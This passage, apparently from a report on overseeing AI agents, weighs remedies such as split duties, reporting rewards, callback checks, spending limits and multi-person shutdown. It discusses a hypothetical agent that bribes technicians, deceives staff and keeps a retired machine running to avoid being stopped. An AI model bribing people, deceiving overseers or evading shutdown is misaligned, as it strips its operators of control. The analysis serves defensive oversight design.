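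### Remedies and what they cost

Separating duties is the practical way to ensure that an AI agent would need two accomplices. One person would request that a machine stay on, another would approve the request, and a third would check that retired machines are off. This takes staff time and slows routine work, and a small company may not have enough people. The AI Act's exception for police and border agencies reflects the same concern about burden.

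A second signature also adds little if neither person reads the request. If two people working independently each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, at least one of them would catch a given command only about 25% of the time (1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25). The real figure would probably be lower, since each might assume that the other had checked. Two approvers work better when each checks something different, such as the work order and the machine itself.

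Rewards for reporting would raise *q*. The invented agent pays less than $100 a favour, so an employer could outbid it with a $500 reward. However, money may not make people more observant. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect on how well people caught the AI's errors. A reward seems more likely to influence a technician who has already noticed something odd and is deciding whether to mention it. The employer would face false alarms, and perhaps staff who falsely claim that an agent contacted them so they can collect the money. It could limit this fraud by paying only when the messages prove genuine, but that might discourage people who are unsure from reporting.

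Rewards and bribery warnings don't help much when the request looks like ordinary work. A technician can confirm such a request through a second channel, for example by phoning the customer on a number already on file instead of one in the message. At three minutes a call, a team that handles 40 requests a day would spend two hours on the phone. The call also has to reach someone who knows what the company wants. If the person who answers just asks the agent whether the request is genuine, the call isn't an independent check. A technician who has knowingly taken money won't make the call.

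Spending limits enforced by a wallet or bank don't depend on anyone's alertness, which is an advantage over asking for approval, given how many of Yan's participants let small purchases through. But a tight limit also blocks legitimate orders, and employees who keep running into it will want it raised. A list of approved recipients could allow a higher limit, because the agent could pay known suppliers but not strangers. New suppliers would then have to wait for someone to add them, and that person could also be careless or deceived. No spending limit would stop an agent from getting people to do it favours for free.

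Shutdown is the last safeguard, and Yue's experience shows that it is fragile when it depends on one person reaching one computer. Several people should be able to cut off an agent's power and network access and revoke its passwords, without relying on the agent to obey a message. If each of three people is available 80% of the time, and their absences are independent, at least one is available 99.2% of the time. The agent would also gain little by deceiving or bribing just one of them.

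Giving more people the power to suspend an agent means more accidental shutdowns, and more people whom an attacker could trick into causing one. If the agent buys office supplies, an unnecessary stop might lose an afternoon's work. In a hospital or a power station it could be dangerous, which is why Article 14 calls for a system to halt "in a safe state". It therefore makes sense to require two people to approve expanding an agent's access but let one person suspend the agent, unless stopping it is hazardous.

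Even a reliable stop button helps only if the company knows the machine is running, so in the invented example nobody would think to press it. Someone other than the technician would have to check the machine in person.
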